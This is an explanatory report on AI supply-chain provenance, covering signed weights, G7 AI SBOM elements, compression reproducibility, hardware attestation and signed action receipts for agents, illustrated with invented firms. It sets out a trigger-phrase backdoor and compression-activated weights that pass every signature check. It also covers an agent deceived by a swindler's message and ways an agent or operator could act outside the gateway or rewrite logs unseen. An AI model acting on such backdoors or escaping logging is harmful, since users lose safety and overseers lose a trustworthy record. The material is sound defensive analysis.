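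Companies will also reach different levels at different times. If Northlight signs only its files, Quayside cannot reconstruct the missing training records later. CoSAI therefore expects companies at level 3 to accept weaker evidence from some suppliers. That is realistic, but an attacker may be able to avoid the strict checks by posing as a supplier that offers little evidence.

The paper sometimes overstates the benefits of signing. It says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", but a signature could just as well help an injured customer prove who released a harmful model. It also says signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only for users who verify the signature and know whose signature to expect, and few users of ordinary software do so.

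Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, set out what a company at level 3 might check. They propose two sets of claims:

- Training claims identify the datasets, code, software environment, settings and type of chip, and include the times of the run and a digest of its logs.
- Release claims identify the model and its file format, declare any code packaged with it, summarise security scans and basic tests, and list the permissions it needs.

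A program called a promotion gate checks these claims before the company trains with a model, fine-tunes it or deploys it. The gate can allow the model, block it or quarantine it until a person has reviewed it. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and records what the supplier would have to provide. If the company also opens the file in an isolated test environment and sees unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

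Tan and colleagues have reported no results for this design yet. They plan to measure which attacks the gate catches, how much delay it adds and how often it stops harmless models. Whether companies could use the gate may depend on the last of these. So few models on Hugging Face have even a dataset listed that a gate requiring full training claims would quarantine nearly all of them.

### The G7's ingredient list for AI

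Governments approached the same problem through SBOMs. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". Experts in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had agreed on 50 elements in seven clusters, which add to those of an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when and with what tool, and the author's signature |
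| System-level properties | 9 | The system's components, how data moves between them, and its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, digest, parent models, training methods, known limitations and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, method of collection, digest, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts and known vulnerabilities |
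| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The dataset cluster is the most demanding. A developer should record whether the data came from web crawling or a commercial agreement, how it was cleaned and labelled, and how any synthetic data was generated. The SBOM should also show whether the dataset includes personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive data. Northlight could describe a private dataset this way without publishing it.

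Some of the other elements would be hard for programs to check. A model's ancestry goes in its general description, along with its capabilities and limitations. The G7's example for the training methods is a link to documentation such as a model card, the page where a developer describes a model. The author's signature on the SBOM covers the link but not the page, so Northlight could later rewrite the page without invalidating the signature.

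Model cards are also inconsistent. In IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, Rakesh Jain, who manages the data platform behind Granite, says "every model provider writes it differently". IBM had most of the information for a full bill of materials for Granite but had not yet made all of it machine-readable.

The G7's elements are voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) predicts that they will still influence contracts and customers' security questionnaires. The working group considered adding an element for how independently an AI system makes decisions, but left it out, partly because countries may cover this in their safety rules.

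### One model, three companies

Quayside fine-tunes gannet, training the model further on old berth bookings. A third company, Ternworks, compresses the result to fit on an ordinary computer, and the port authority downloads the compressed version. If all three companies reach CoSAI's second level, their signed records contain the following, with one digest for all the files of each model.

```
model               digest    signed by     claimed parent
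gannet              a41c      Northlight    none
gannet-harbour      77e0      Quayside      gannet, a41c
gannet-harbour-q4   d3b9      Ternworks     gannet-harbour, 77e0
```

Northlight's signature proves that it released the files with digest a41c. It doesn't cover the port authority's copy, because fine-tuning and compression each changed the weights and therefore the digest. Quayside's signature proves that Quayside released gannet-harbour and that it claims to have made it from gannet. Ternworks's signature does the same for the compressed file. The port authority can confirm that the digests link each file to the one it was reportedly made from, but it has to trust each company's account of what happened in between.

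At level 1 the last column would be missing, and the port authority would have three valid signatures with no connection between them. Many models today have neither a signature nor a stated parent. *modelDNA* cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, and says the parentage of the rest depends almost entirely on "the honor system".

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which other models it was derived from. The *modelDNA* method reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes from a model with 7 billion weights and compares it with samples from other models. It can also estimate the proportions of each model in a blend. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) uses patterns that remain in the weights after common kinds of further training. These methods do not depend on the uploader's honesty, but they give only statistical evidence of a relationship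 and do not reveal what Quayside taught the model.

The compression step is easier to check than the training, because it is a short calculation that others can repeat. It stores each weight as a small whole number, and stores one scale for each block of weights. With a scale of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.62 becomes 6, which the computer later reads as 0.6. If the port authority had gannet-harbour and all of Ternworks's settings, it could repeat the compression and compare the digests.

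Liu and Tsai examined how many compressed models came with enough information for that. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. Two contained no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed. The original weights and calibration data were available for as many as 148, but all 198 lacked a full record of how the compression program was built, including the compiler and its settings.

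Such details matter because processors round differently. Some calculate a multiplication and an addition in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The tiny difference can cause the program to select another scale, which changes the stored numbers for a whole block.

The result of zero out of 198 describes what publishers record, but the files themselves are often reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories. On one common type of processor, they matched seven exactly once they supplied the rounding setting and the number format for each part of the model. The eighth came from an older version of the program and never matched. In a separate test, turning off the one-step calculation made two types of processor produce the same results in all four formats tried. It increased the model's prediction error by 0.06%, too little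 to distinguish from chance.

An approximate match would not be enough to rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai compared honest compressions made on different systems and found that the ordinary variation between them could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights. Their statistical tests completely missed a targeted change to one part of the model. They therefore recommend that the company doing the compression sign a list of all its inputs: the parent model's digest, the settings, the calibration data and the build environment. Anyone could then repeat the compression and expect identical bytes.

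### Why no signature rules out a backdoor

Suppose a Northlight employee secretly trains gannet to recommend an unsafe berth whenever a question contains a certain phrase. Northlight signs the model without knowing this. Quayside's fine-tuning does not remove the behaviour, and Ternworks compresses the model without tampering with it. All three signatures are valid, the digests match from one step to the next, and repeating the compression gives the same file. The port authority's history of the model is accurate, but these checks do not detect the backdoor.

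The attack on dforge-mcp was similar, since the platform correctly built and signed a malicious commit. But an investigator could find that malicious code by reading the commit, which nobody can do for a backdoor in a model's weights. Signed test results might not help either, because a tester who does not know the secret phrase is unlikely to try it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning the files cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

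Checking the compression can even give false assurance, because an attacker can prepare weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after compression. Ternworks would then create the harmful version by following the correct procedure, and Liu and Tsai say that repeating the procedure can't detect this attack. Once somebody noticed the problem, investigators could still use signed records to trace gannet-harbour-q4 back to Northlight, warn everyone else who had built on gannet, and examine the training data if Northlight had kept it.

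### Models behind an online service

Many people use AI models only through a website or an API. If the port authority used gannet this way, it would have no file to compute a digest from. Northlight could switch to a compressed copy to save money, or to a different model, and its signature on the original files would still be valid. Under the G7's guidance, SBOM authors should mark a model's digest as unknown if they can't access the file.

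Hardware attestation can provide some evidence. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from other software on the machine. The processor measures the program, which means that it computes an identifier similar to a digest, and signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A user could check gannet as follows:

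1. The port authority sends Northlight's server a random number, so that the server cannot reuse an old answer.
2. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the measurement of the program that runs the model, and the digest of the weights that the program loaded.
3. The port authority verifies the manufacturer's signature and compares the measurement and digest with the ones it expects.
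4. It sends its questions over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

Northlight would have to publish a digest of the weights, but not the weights themselves. Somebody would also have to examine the program that runs them, because the port authority cannot judge a measurement by itself.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* addresses the opposite problem, in which a developer lets a customer run a secret model on the customer's own machines. It describes Weight Custody Manifests, a draft format that names a model and the programs allowed to run it. The weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only after the customer's hardware proves that it is running an approved program. The format can also refer to the model's OMS signature.

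In a demonstration, the service released a key to an approved program and refused it to an altered one. The demonstration used simulated hardware evidence and a dummy key, so it showed that the release rule worked but not that the hardware could protect a secret. The Agentic AI Foundation also warns that an approved program may be unsafe. If the program can export the weights, the attested copy can too.

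Hardware attestation requires ongoing work as well as the purchase of suitable processors. Every update to the program changes its measurement, so the developer has to review and approve the new version before the service will release the key to it. Under the draft format, the customer's system must also renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the system must stop serving the model and delete the key. An organisation that relies on the model therefore also needs the approval service to be available.

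Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust chip manufacturers. Northlight would publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a digest, and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The port authority could check the proof without seeing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research on similar proofs for training, which would let a developer show that it followed a specific process without revealing the details.

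The main obstacle is that producing such a proof generally takes far more computation than the calculation it covers, and training a large model already takes a great deal. In a less computationally demanding approach, called proof of learning, the developer saves intermediate versions of the weights during training so that a checker can repeat a few stretches of the run instead of all of it. The checker has to allow for rounding differences, which leaves some room for cheating. The developer also has to plan for the check in advance because, as *Training Leaves Traces* notes, models that are already public lack the necessary records.

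## 2025 to 2026: signed records of what AI agents do

A signature on a model's weights shows who released the model, but not what the model did afterwards. What the model did matters most for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a database or a payment service. An action receipt is a signed record of one such call. By August 2026, developers had proposed at least eight formats for action receipts, and several vendors had software that produced them. In most of these designs, the company that runs the agent also signs the receipts.

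### How an action differs from a file

Suppose the port authority pays Quayside to run berthdesk, an agent that uses gannet to answer messages from boat owners. When an owner cancels a mooring, berthdesk can refund the fee through Fairlead, an invented payment company.

Anyone can download the file that tidetable's provenance refers to and compute its digest. A record of a refund is harder to check, because a refund consists of a request, a reply and a changed bank balance. Quayside can compute digests of the two messages, but an outsider can check those digests only if somebody kept the messages and will share them. An outsider could test a package's provenance by rebuilding the package, but repeating the refund to test its record would pay the boat owner twice.

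Actions are also more private than releases and far more numerous. Creating and checking receipts takes little computing. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt on a laptop, and estimated that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Publishing them is harder. At 100,000 receipts a day, the port authority alone would publish 4 million in about 40 days, as many as the signatures Sigstore had recorded by October 2022.

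The record keepers also have different interests. Tidetable's maintainer publishes provenance to reassure users. But if berthdesk refunds €4,000 instead of €400, the port authority will look for the cause in a log that Quayside wrote and can edit, and Quayside may have to pay for the mistake.

### A receipt, field by field

The simplified receipt below combines fields from several proposals, mainly *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026). Quayside's gateway, a program between berthdesk and its tools, checks each call against a policy and signs the receipt.

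```
receipt            41
time               14 September 2026, 10:32:07
agent              berthdesk, running gannet
principal          port authority
tool               issue_refund
input digest       sha256: 8e21...b07c
output digest      sha256: 30fa...116d
policy             refund rules, sha256: c9d4...72e8
decision           allow
previous receipt   sha256: a0d2...5f19
signature          Quayside's gateway
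```

| Field | What it records | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | The agent's name, and perhaps its model | Whether the name is right, since the signer chooses it |
| Principal | On whose behalf the agent acted | Whether that person or organisation wanted this action |
| Tool | The tool that the agent called | What the tool did with the call |
| Input and output digests | Fingerprints of the request and the reply | The contents, unless somebody kept the messages |
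| Policy | Which version of the rules applied | Whether the rules were sensible |
| Decision | Whether the gateway let the call through | Whether it applied the rules correctly |
| Previous receipt | The digest of receipt 40 | Whether later receipts are missing |
| Signature | Which key signed all of the above | Who controls the key |

A gateway can also sign receipts for calls it blocks. Farley's format distinguishes a refusal by the policy from a refusal by the agent itself, which would help an investigator determine whether an agent tried to delete a database.

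The proposals leave out the messages because receipts may circulate for years among auditors and other outsiders. But outsiders can use a digest to confirm a guess, as they can in Sigstore's log. A refund of up to €500 has only 50,000 possible values in cents, so if the request contained nothing else, anyone could try them all. Toraman therefore allows a keyed digest, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

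The agent and principal are the hardest fields to fill in reliably. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If berthdesk and three other agents use the same key, Fairlead cannot tell which of them asked for the refund. Quayside can also run many copies of one agent at once. If berthdesk passes the job to a second agent, the receipt should show that the port authority authorised berthdesk and that berthdesk authorised the second agent. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain of authorisations.

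Toraman addresses part of the problem with a separate list of which keys may sign for which agent. Without the list, a receipt identifies only a key. The port authority must also get the key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger can put his own key next to his own signature. Farley's format did not clearly rule this out until June 2026, after a public test of the previous version exposed the gap.

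### What the refund receipt exposes

Each receipt contains the digest of the one before, so together they form a chain:

```
receipt   action                 previous   own digest
40        look up the booking    19c4       a0d2
41        refund €400            a0d2       77be
42        email the boat owner   77be       e513
```

If somebody deletes receipt 41, receipt 42 still refers to digest 77be, but the receipt now before it has digest a0d2. The port authority would see that a receipt is missing and where. Other false or missing records are harder to find.

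| What happened | What the port authority finds |
| --- | --- |
| An employee without the signing key edits receipt 41 | The signature does not match |
| An employee deletes receipt 41 | The chain breaks at receipt 42 |
| Quayside deletes the newest receipts | A shorter chain that passes every check |
| Quayside edits receipt 41 and signs the rest of the chain again | A chain that passes every check |
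| Berthdesk makes a refund without going through the gateway | No receipt and no gap |
| A swindler's message tricks berthdesk into refunding the wrong person | A valid and accurate receipt |

An outside witness can expose the third and fourth cases. If the port authority saves the digest of the newest receipt every hour, Quayside cannot later shorten or rewrite the chain up to that point without causing a mismatch. A witness would also reveal whether Quayside kept one chain for the port authority and another for its auditor.

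A witness would not reveal the refund that bypassed the gateway. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, says that a chain can support the claim that nobody has altered the log, but not the claim that the log shows everything the agent did. Like the packages that TanStack's hijacked workflow signed, the swindler's refund was the harmful result of a genuine process. Its receipt would still help investigators find the message that caused it.

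### Agent nonrepudiation and omitted actions

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, define what a complete record would have to achieve. Their paper is mainly about researchers who invent or alter results, but it extends the idea to agents. It starts with a rule D that selects which actions need a record, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. A system provides agent nonrepudiation with respect to D if, for every action x that an agent carries out and for which D(x) = 1, the record has an entry that ties together:

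- the identity of the agent that performed x
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the position of x in the order of the session

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these after the session, a verifier will reject the entry and identify it.

This definition is stricter than a chain of receipts because it covers every selected action that took place, recorded or not. Keita and Homan therefore ask for completeness "by construction", meaning no selected action can take effect before its entry exists. Instructing an agent to keep a log does not qualify, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. Quayside's gateway would have to store a receipt before sending the request to Fairlead.

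The entry must include the output, which is awkward for actions such as refunds because Fairlead replies only after it has moved the money. A practical system would need one entry before the refund and another for the result, and a crash between the two would leave the refund's outcome unknown. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), a proposal for combining different kinds of receipt, includes a second record of this kind, in which whoever carried out the action signs a digest of the observed effect.

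Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a tool that records agent sessions. A hook in the agent's software writes an entry for each selected action before the action takes effect, and an outside service signs the record but sees only digests. The entries also show which agent started which, so an operator cannot later blame one agent for another's action.

The outside service holds the signing key, so Quayside could not rewrite a finished session, but it would still control the computer that runs the hook. Keita and Homan acknowledge that K-Veritas cannot stop somebody who tampers with the operating system. That may be acceptable for catching a researcher who edits a table. With an agent, the party being checked is often the operator, who usually has access to the operating system. Quayside could also log in to Fairlead with berthdesk's password from another program that has no hook.

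### Letting the payment company sign

Figuera proposes that the service that receives a call should sign the receipt, since it saw the request and Quayside doesn't control it. His protocol, Sello, would handle berthdesk's refund as follows:

1. Berthdesk sends Fairlead the request with an authorisation token. The token contains the port authority's public encryption key, and its issuer has signed it so that Quayside cannot substitute another key.
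2. Fairlead verifies the token and makes or refuses the refund.
3. Fairlead writes a receipt with the time, the result, and digests of the request and the reply. It encrypts the receipt so that only the port authority can read it, then signs it.
4. Fairlead publishes the encrypted receipt in a transparency log, along with a digest of the token.
5. The port authority searches the log for that digest, verifies Fairlead's signature and decrypts the receipt.

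Even if Quayside deleted receipt 41 and signed its whole chain again, Fairlead's receipt would remain in the log. Berthdesk could not forge a Fairlead receipt, even if an attacker had taken over Berthdesk. A thief who stole Fairlead's key could put any date in a false receipt but could not change the time at which the log recorded it. The port authority would reject everything the log received after Fairlead reported the theft.

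Actions can still be left out of the record when no outside service is involved. If berthdesk copied the boat owners' addresses to a file on Quayside's own server, nobody else would see it. Fairlead might also help Quayside hide something. A dishonest log could return only ten of its twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check. Sigstore's public log, which Sello uses as its example, may not support the search in step 5 without additional software. The port authority also has to know which tokens to search for, so it would miss a refund made with a token it didn't know about.

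Figuera sketches two remedies. A service could publish its receipts in several logs, so that they could still be found if one log omitted them. Chosen services could also send a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds during a session, so that a gap in these receipts would be suspicious. Sello's first version does not include heartbeats, and an operator might find a way to block them.

For refunds, the port authority could already compare Quayside's log with Fairlead's ordinary account statement. A signed receipt would be easier to show to a court or an insurer. Signed receipts would probably help more with services that send no statements, such as a database that an agent can edit.

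Figuera says that no service had adopted Sello in 2026 and that none had a reason to. He compares it with seven rival systems and concludes that only Sello combines receiver signing, encryption, a public log and a way for owners to find their receipts. The comparison is not entirely reliable, because it marks Signet as lacking receiver signing even though the same paper explains that Signet's servers sign receipts with their own keys. In the other six systems, the signer is the agent, its platform or something else on the operator's side.

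### Proof before the action

Quayside's gateway can stop a wrong refund, which a receipt cannot do, but Fairlead has to trust that the gateway applied the rules. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof that its action follows an agreed rule, and that the receiving service reject the action if the proof fails.

Gabbay's method turns the rule into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a refund must equal the fee that the boat owner paid, and it must either be at most €500 or have a manager's approval. In simplified form, the rule is:

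```
(refund - fee)² + limit × approval = 0

limit      0 if the refund is at most €500, otherwise 1
approval   0 if a manager approved the refund, otherwise 1
```

Here is the calculation for three refunds that no manager approved:

| Refund | Fee paid | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €400 | €400 | 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | Accept |
| €600 | €600 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | Reject |
| €4,000 | €400 | 12,960,000 + 1 × 1 = 12,960,001 | Reject |

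Addition works for "and" because no term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Multiplication works for "or" because a product is zero if at least one factor is zero.

Quayside would then produce a short cryptographic proof that the total is zero. The certificate would contain the proof, the proposed action, the public data needed to check it, and identifiers for the rule and the approved verification settings. Fairlead could verify the certificate without inspecting berthdesk or repeating its work. Some data can stay private, so Quayside could prove that a manager had approved a refund without naming the manager.

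The proof shows only that the refund follows from the numbers entered. If Quayside could choose the fee, it could enter €4,000 and prove that the refund matched, so Fairlead would have to take the fee from its own records. Gabbay also points out that a certificate does not prove that the rule is wise or that the software that translated it is free of bugs. Some conditions are hard to write as formulas, such as whether a boat owner's excuse for a late cancellation is reasonable.

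This proposal is less developed than receipts. Gabbay describes the translation into a practical proof system as ongoing work, and says the remaining tasks include measuring the computation required and writing templates for common rules. A company that used certificates would still need receipts, because proof that a refund is allowed does not show that anyone issued it.

### One standard and many individual drafts

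The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a related standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). A signer submits a signed statement to a transparency service, which checks it against the service's registration rules, adds it to an append-only record and returns a "receipt". The receipt proves that the statement is in the record, but it does not prove that an agent did something.

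SCITT has passed public review and has IETF consensus. It could supply the outside witness that a chain of action receipts needs, but it does not define an action receipt, and Birkholz and colleagues limit their examples to software supply chains. Quayside could still register a false receipt, as it could with Sigstore's logs, but could not remove it later.

The formats for action receipts have a much lower status. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and the IETF does not endorse a draft by posting it on its website. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Each of the four drafts below is an individual submission by a single author. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) covers decisions by a model instead of tool calls.

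| Draft | Author's organisation | What a receipt records | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farley | ScopeBlind | Whether a policy allowed a tool call | Revised August 2026 |
| Toraman | NordenSoft | An action, its principal and the policy's verdict, in a form that SCITT services accept | Expires 25 December 2026 |
| Sahu | kriya native | An attempted action and its outcome | Expires 17 February 2027 |
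| Chueayen | Aqta Technologies | The outcome of a model's decision on a request | Expires 9 February 2027 |

Toraman's draft has the SCITT working group's name at the top, but its file name lacks the "draft-ietf-scitt" prefix used for documents the group has adopted. In May 2026, Figuera found no working group draft that applied SCITT to agents' tool calls. The newest version of Farley's draft, *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), came out in August, when the IETF's document tracker still listed the previous version as an individual draft.

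The drafts overlap in purpose, but software written for one cannot check another's chain of receipts. Toraman computes the link to the previous receipt without that receipt's signature. Farley includes the signature but first converts the receipt to a standard notation. Sahu uses the previous receipt's exact bytes, so a verifier need not agree with the signer on notation. Any of these could work. Sahu acknowledges that signing and linking the records are not new ideas. *Authorization Evidence Chains* tries to make existing receipts work together by checking that they all refer to the same action.

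Some developers have tried to add receipts to the software standards. In April 2026, a proposal to in-toto's attestation project described a predicate for a single access decision. An action has no file to use as the subject, so the digest of the request could be the subject instead. Farley also suggests that when an agent builds software, its receipts can serve as SLSA provenance at levels 1 and 2. A gateway on a programmer's laptop would not qualify for level 2, which requires a hosted platform.

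### Products, pilots and payments

Farley's draft lists 11 implementations and more than 10,000 downloads a month. Eight come from ScopeBlind or Veritas Acta, both Farley's projects. The other three are from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Sigstore, and none of them signs action receipts. Microsoft's toolkit reads receipts made by other software, Amazon's evaluates policies, and Sigstore's log can store receipts, as Farley has shown in a trial. tommylauren, a GitHub user whose sign-off address begins with "tfarley", contributed the physical sensor example to Microsoft's toolkit. The list shows that receipts can work with large companies' software, but not that those companies use them for their own agents.

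Evidence of commercial use is somewhat better elsewhere. Sahu says his format is part of commercially available Mac software that records agents' actions on individual computers and across companies, but he doesn't say how many customers it has. Figuera describes a product that signs a receipt for every tool call, made by Attested Intelligence, which targets defence, finance and healthcare. Another product, Pipelock, signs records in a separate program that runs alongside the agent. Its developers rank this above signing inside the agent but below signing by an independent witness, which they have planned but not released.

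All three products run on the operator's side. They can help a company investigate its own agents, or show an auditor that nobody without the key has edited the log. They are less useful to a customer who suspects the company itself.

Payments would be a natural place for receipts because both sides already need to agree on what happened. Farley's draft includes a spending receipt that records the amount, the currency and whether the purchase was within the agent's authority. It shows roughly how much of the budget the agent has used, for example less than 25%, but hides the total so that a seller cannot raise the price to match. It also omits the names of the agent and the organisation, which protects the buyer's privacy but means that the receipt alone cannot settle a dispute over which agent made a purchase. The receipt records permission to pay, not the payment itself. None of the 11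 implementations on Farley's list belongs to a payment company.

Figuera names three payment systems for agents that were emerging in 2026: Stripe Machine Payments, Skyfire's KYAPay, and a protocol from Cloudflare and Stripe. He proposes that such systems could pay only services that issue receipts.

### Who could do what registries did

PyPI and npm could spread attestations because every package passed through them, they already identified uploaders, and they could change the tools maintainers used. An AI agent's actions, however, do not all pass through a single service.

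Payment companies come closest for actions that involve money. Fairlead sees every refund that berthdesk requests through it, has the port authority as a customer and can refuse a request. If it returned a signed receipt with every reply, its customers would get receipts without asking. If it followed Figuera's suggestion and made receipts a condition of payment, every shop and service that wanted to sell to agents would have to issue them.

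For other tools, the best place for a default may be the software that connects them to agents. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of calling tools, which Farley notes has no built-in auditing. If the standard software for building an MCP server signed a receipt for each call, developers would issue receipts without deciding to, as Python maintainers did with attestations. The receipts would be independent only if somebody other than the agent's operator ran the server. But an MCP server can run on the same computer as the agent, and Quayside would then control both.

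A cloud company that hosts agents could do for them what GitHub Actions does for builds. It could record every call that leaves an agent and sign the record with a key that Quayside cannot reach. This would cover more kinds of action than a payment company sees, but it would concentrate trust in a few hosts. A host that also sells agents would be signing records about its own products.

Large organisations do not have to wait for any of these. If the port authority ran the agent, the database and the gateway itself, it could refuse any action that lacked a receipt, much as Google refuses to start programs without the right provenance. The port authority's own auditors would benefit immediately, but a boat owner who disputed a refund would still have to trust the port authority's records.

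Someone also has to check the receipts. Figuera suggests comparing an agent's own log with the receipts from the services it called, with an alarm if a refund appears in only one of them. The port authority would have more reason to do this than most programmers have to check a free package, because the missing money would be its own.

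## Late 2026: who could require attestations for AI

The EU's AI Act and the US government's rules for buying AI both require records, but neither requires developers to sign a model's weights or operators to sign an agent's actions. A company could edit its logs just before an inspection, and the change could go undetected unless an outsider holds a signed copy or a digest of the original.

### The EU AI Act: logs anyone in the company can edit

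The AI Act became law in 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These are its main duties on records:

| Record | Who keeps it | For how long | Signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Provider | 10 years | On test reports |
| Declaration that the system meets the Act | Provider | 10 years | Yes |
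| Automatic logs of the system in use | Provider and user, each for the logs they control | At least 6 months | None |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Must stay up to date | None |

Suppose Quayside adapts gannet to rank applicants for jobs at the port. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires the people responsible for testing to date and sign their reports. Quayside's head of testing could comply without recording which weights she had tested. The declaration comes closer to an attestation because it must be machine-readable and identify the system by name, type and any other unambiguous reference that makes it traceable. A digest would be the ideal reference, but a version number would probably meet the requirement.

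Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help people notice dangerous situations and follow how the system works in practice, but it doesn't require anything that would reveal whether a log had been edited. Standards bodies have been working on a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that could add such a requirement. Article 15 still gives companies some reason to check signatures, because high-risk systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to tamper with their training data or pre-trained components. However, the company that keeps a log is more likely to falsify it than an outsider is.

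Many agents fall outside these rules. Berthdesk, which refunds mooring fees, would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require Quayside to log its refunds. Otsuka and colleagues add that the Act does not settle who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority, and that no other jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents either.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models such as gannet have had to document the model's training for the EU's AI Office on request and inform companies that build on the model, though most openly licensed models are exempt from both duties. Under the Commission's guidelines,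 a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. Quayside would use far less, so unless it puts gannet-harbour into a high-risk system, the Act barely covers the link between the two models.

Signatures could still end up in these documents indirectly. Morgan Lewis notes that the G7's voluntary ingredient list for AI overlaps with the Act's technical documentation, and thinks EU guidance on that documentation could follow the list. The list includes digests and the author's signature, so a company that used it for its AI Act documentation would produce something close to an attestation.

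### What the US government asks when it buys AI

OMB stopped requiring the self-attestation form for software in January 2026 and has set no equivalent requirement for AI. Its main AI rules are three memoranda from 2025. M-25-21 directs agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them. M-25-22, on purchasing, mainly covers competition, data rights and dependence on a single vendor. M-26-04, issued in December, covers large language models and directs agencies to obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card. Otsuka and colleagues describe a model card as a disclosure, not a verifiable credential, because it cannot prove that the model in use is the one on the card.

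An agency could refuse an unsigned model at delivery, but it would itself have to write that condition into the contract. Most agencies have little reason to go first, since they would need staff who could verify the signature and a supplier willing to provide one.

A US rule restricting certain Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars shows how such a requirement can be scaled back. According to Morgan Lewis, the draft would have made importers and manufacturers file an SBOM, or a similar list for hardware, with a yearly declaration. Commenters objected that the lists were sensitive. Under the final rule, in effect since March 2025, companies instead have to certify that they have investigated their supply chains, keep the evidence, and hand it over on request.

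AI developers would probably object even more, because their training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. Letting them file only a digest of the dataset list would address part of the objection. An inspector who later asked for the list could check it against the digest to confirm that the developer had not rewritten it.

### NIST's work on agents

NIST could provide a common format, but it cannot make anyone use it. In early 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents. In it, NIST asks how agents can log their actions so that tampering shows, and how to tie an action to the person who authorised it. Developers of action receipts are trying to answer the same questions. Otsuka and colleagues found that the paper was heading in the right direction but gave no guidance that anyone could implement. The Center for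 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies on testing, also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

They rated ten standards and guidance documents for agents and judged only one entry, SPIFFE and related work at the IETF, ready for production. SPIFFE gives each running program a short-lived certificate, much as Sigstore gives one to a build workflow. With SPIFFE, Fairlead could confirm that a refund request came from a genuine copy of Quayside's program, but not that the port authority wanted the refund. OAuth, the usual way to let one program act for a user, can handle a single step of delegation but not a chain of agents.

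NIST's earlier framework for secure software gained its influence when OMB made following it a condition of sale. A standard for AI agents would need a similar requirement, and under current purchasing policy each federal agency would have to impose it separately.

### Three bills about frontier models

Congress is considering three bills on the most advanced AI models, and none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would examine the developers:

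| Bill | Who examines | Power over releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

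Evaluations create a practical need for digests. If an evaluator tests gannet in March and Northlight releases it in May, someone has to establish that the weights are the same. A signed test result containing the digest would do this, but it would not cover changes outside the weights, such as new tools or instructions.

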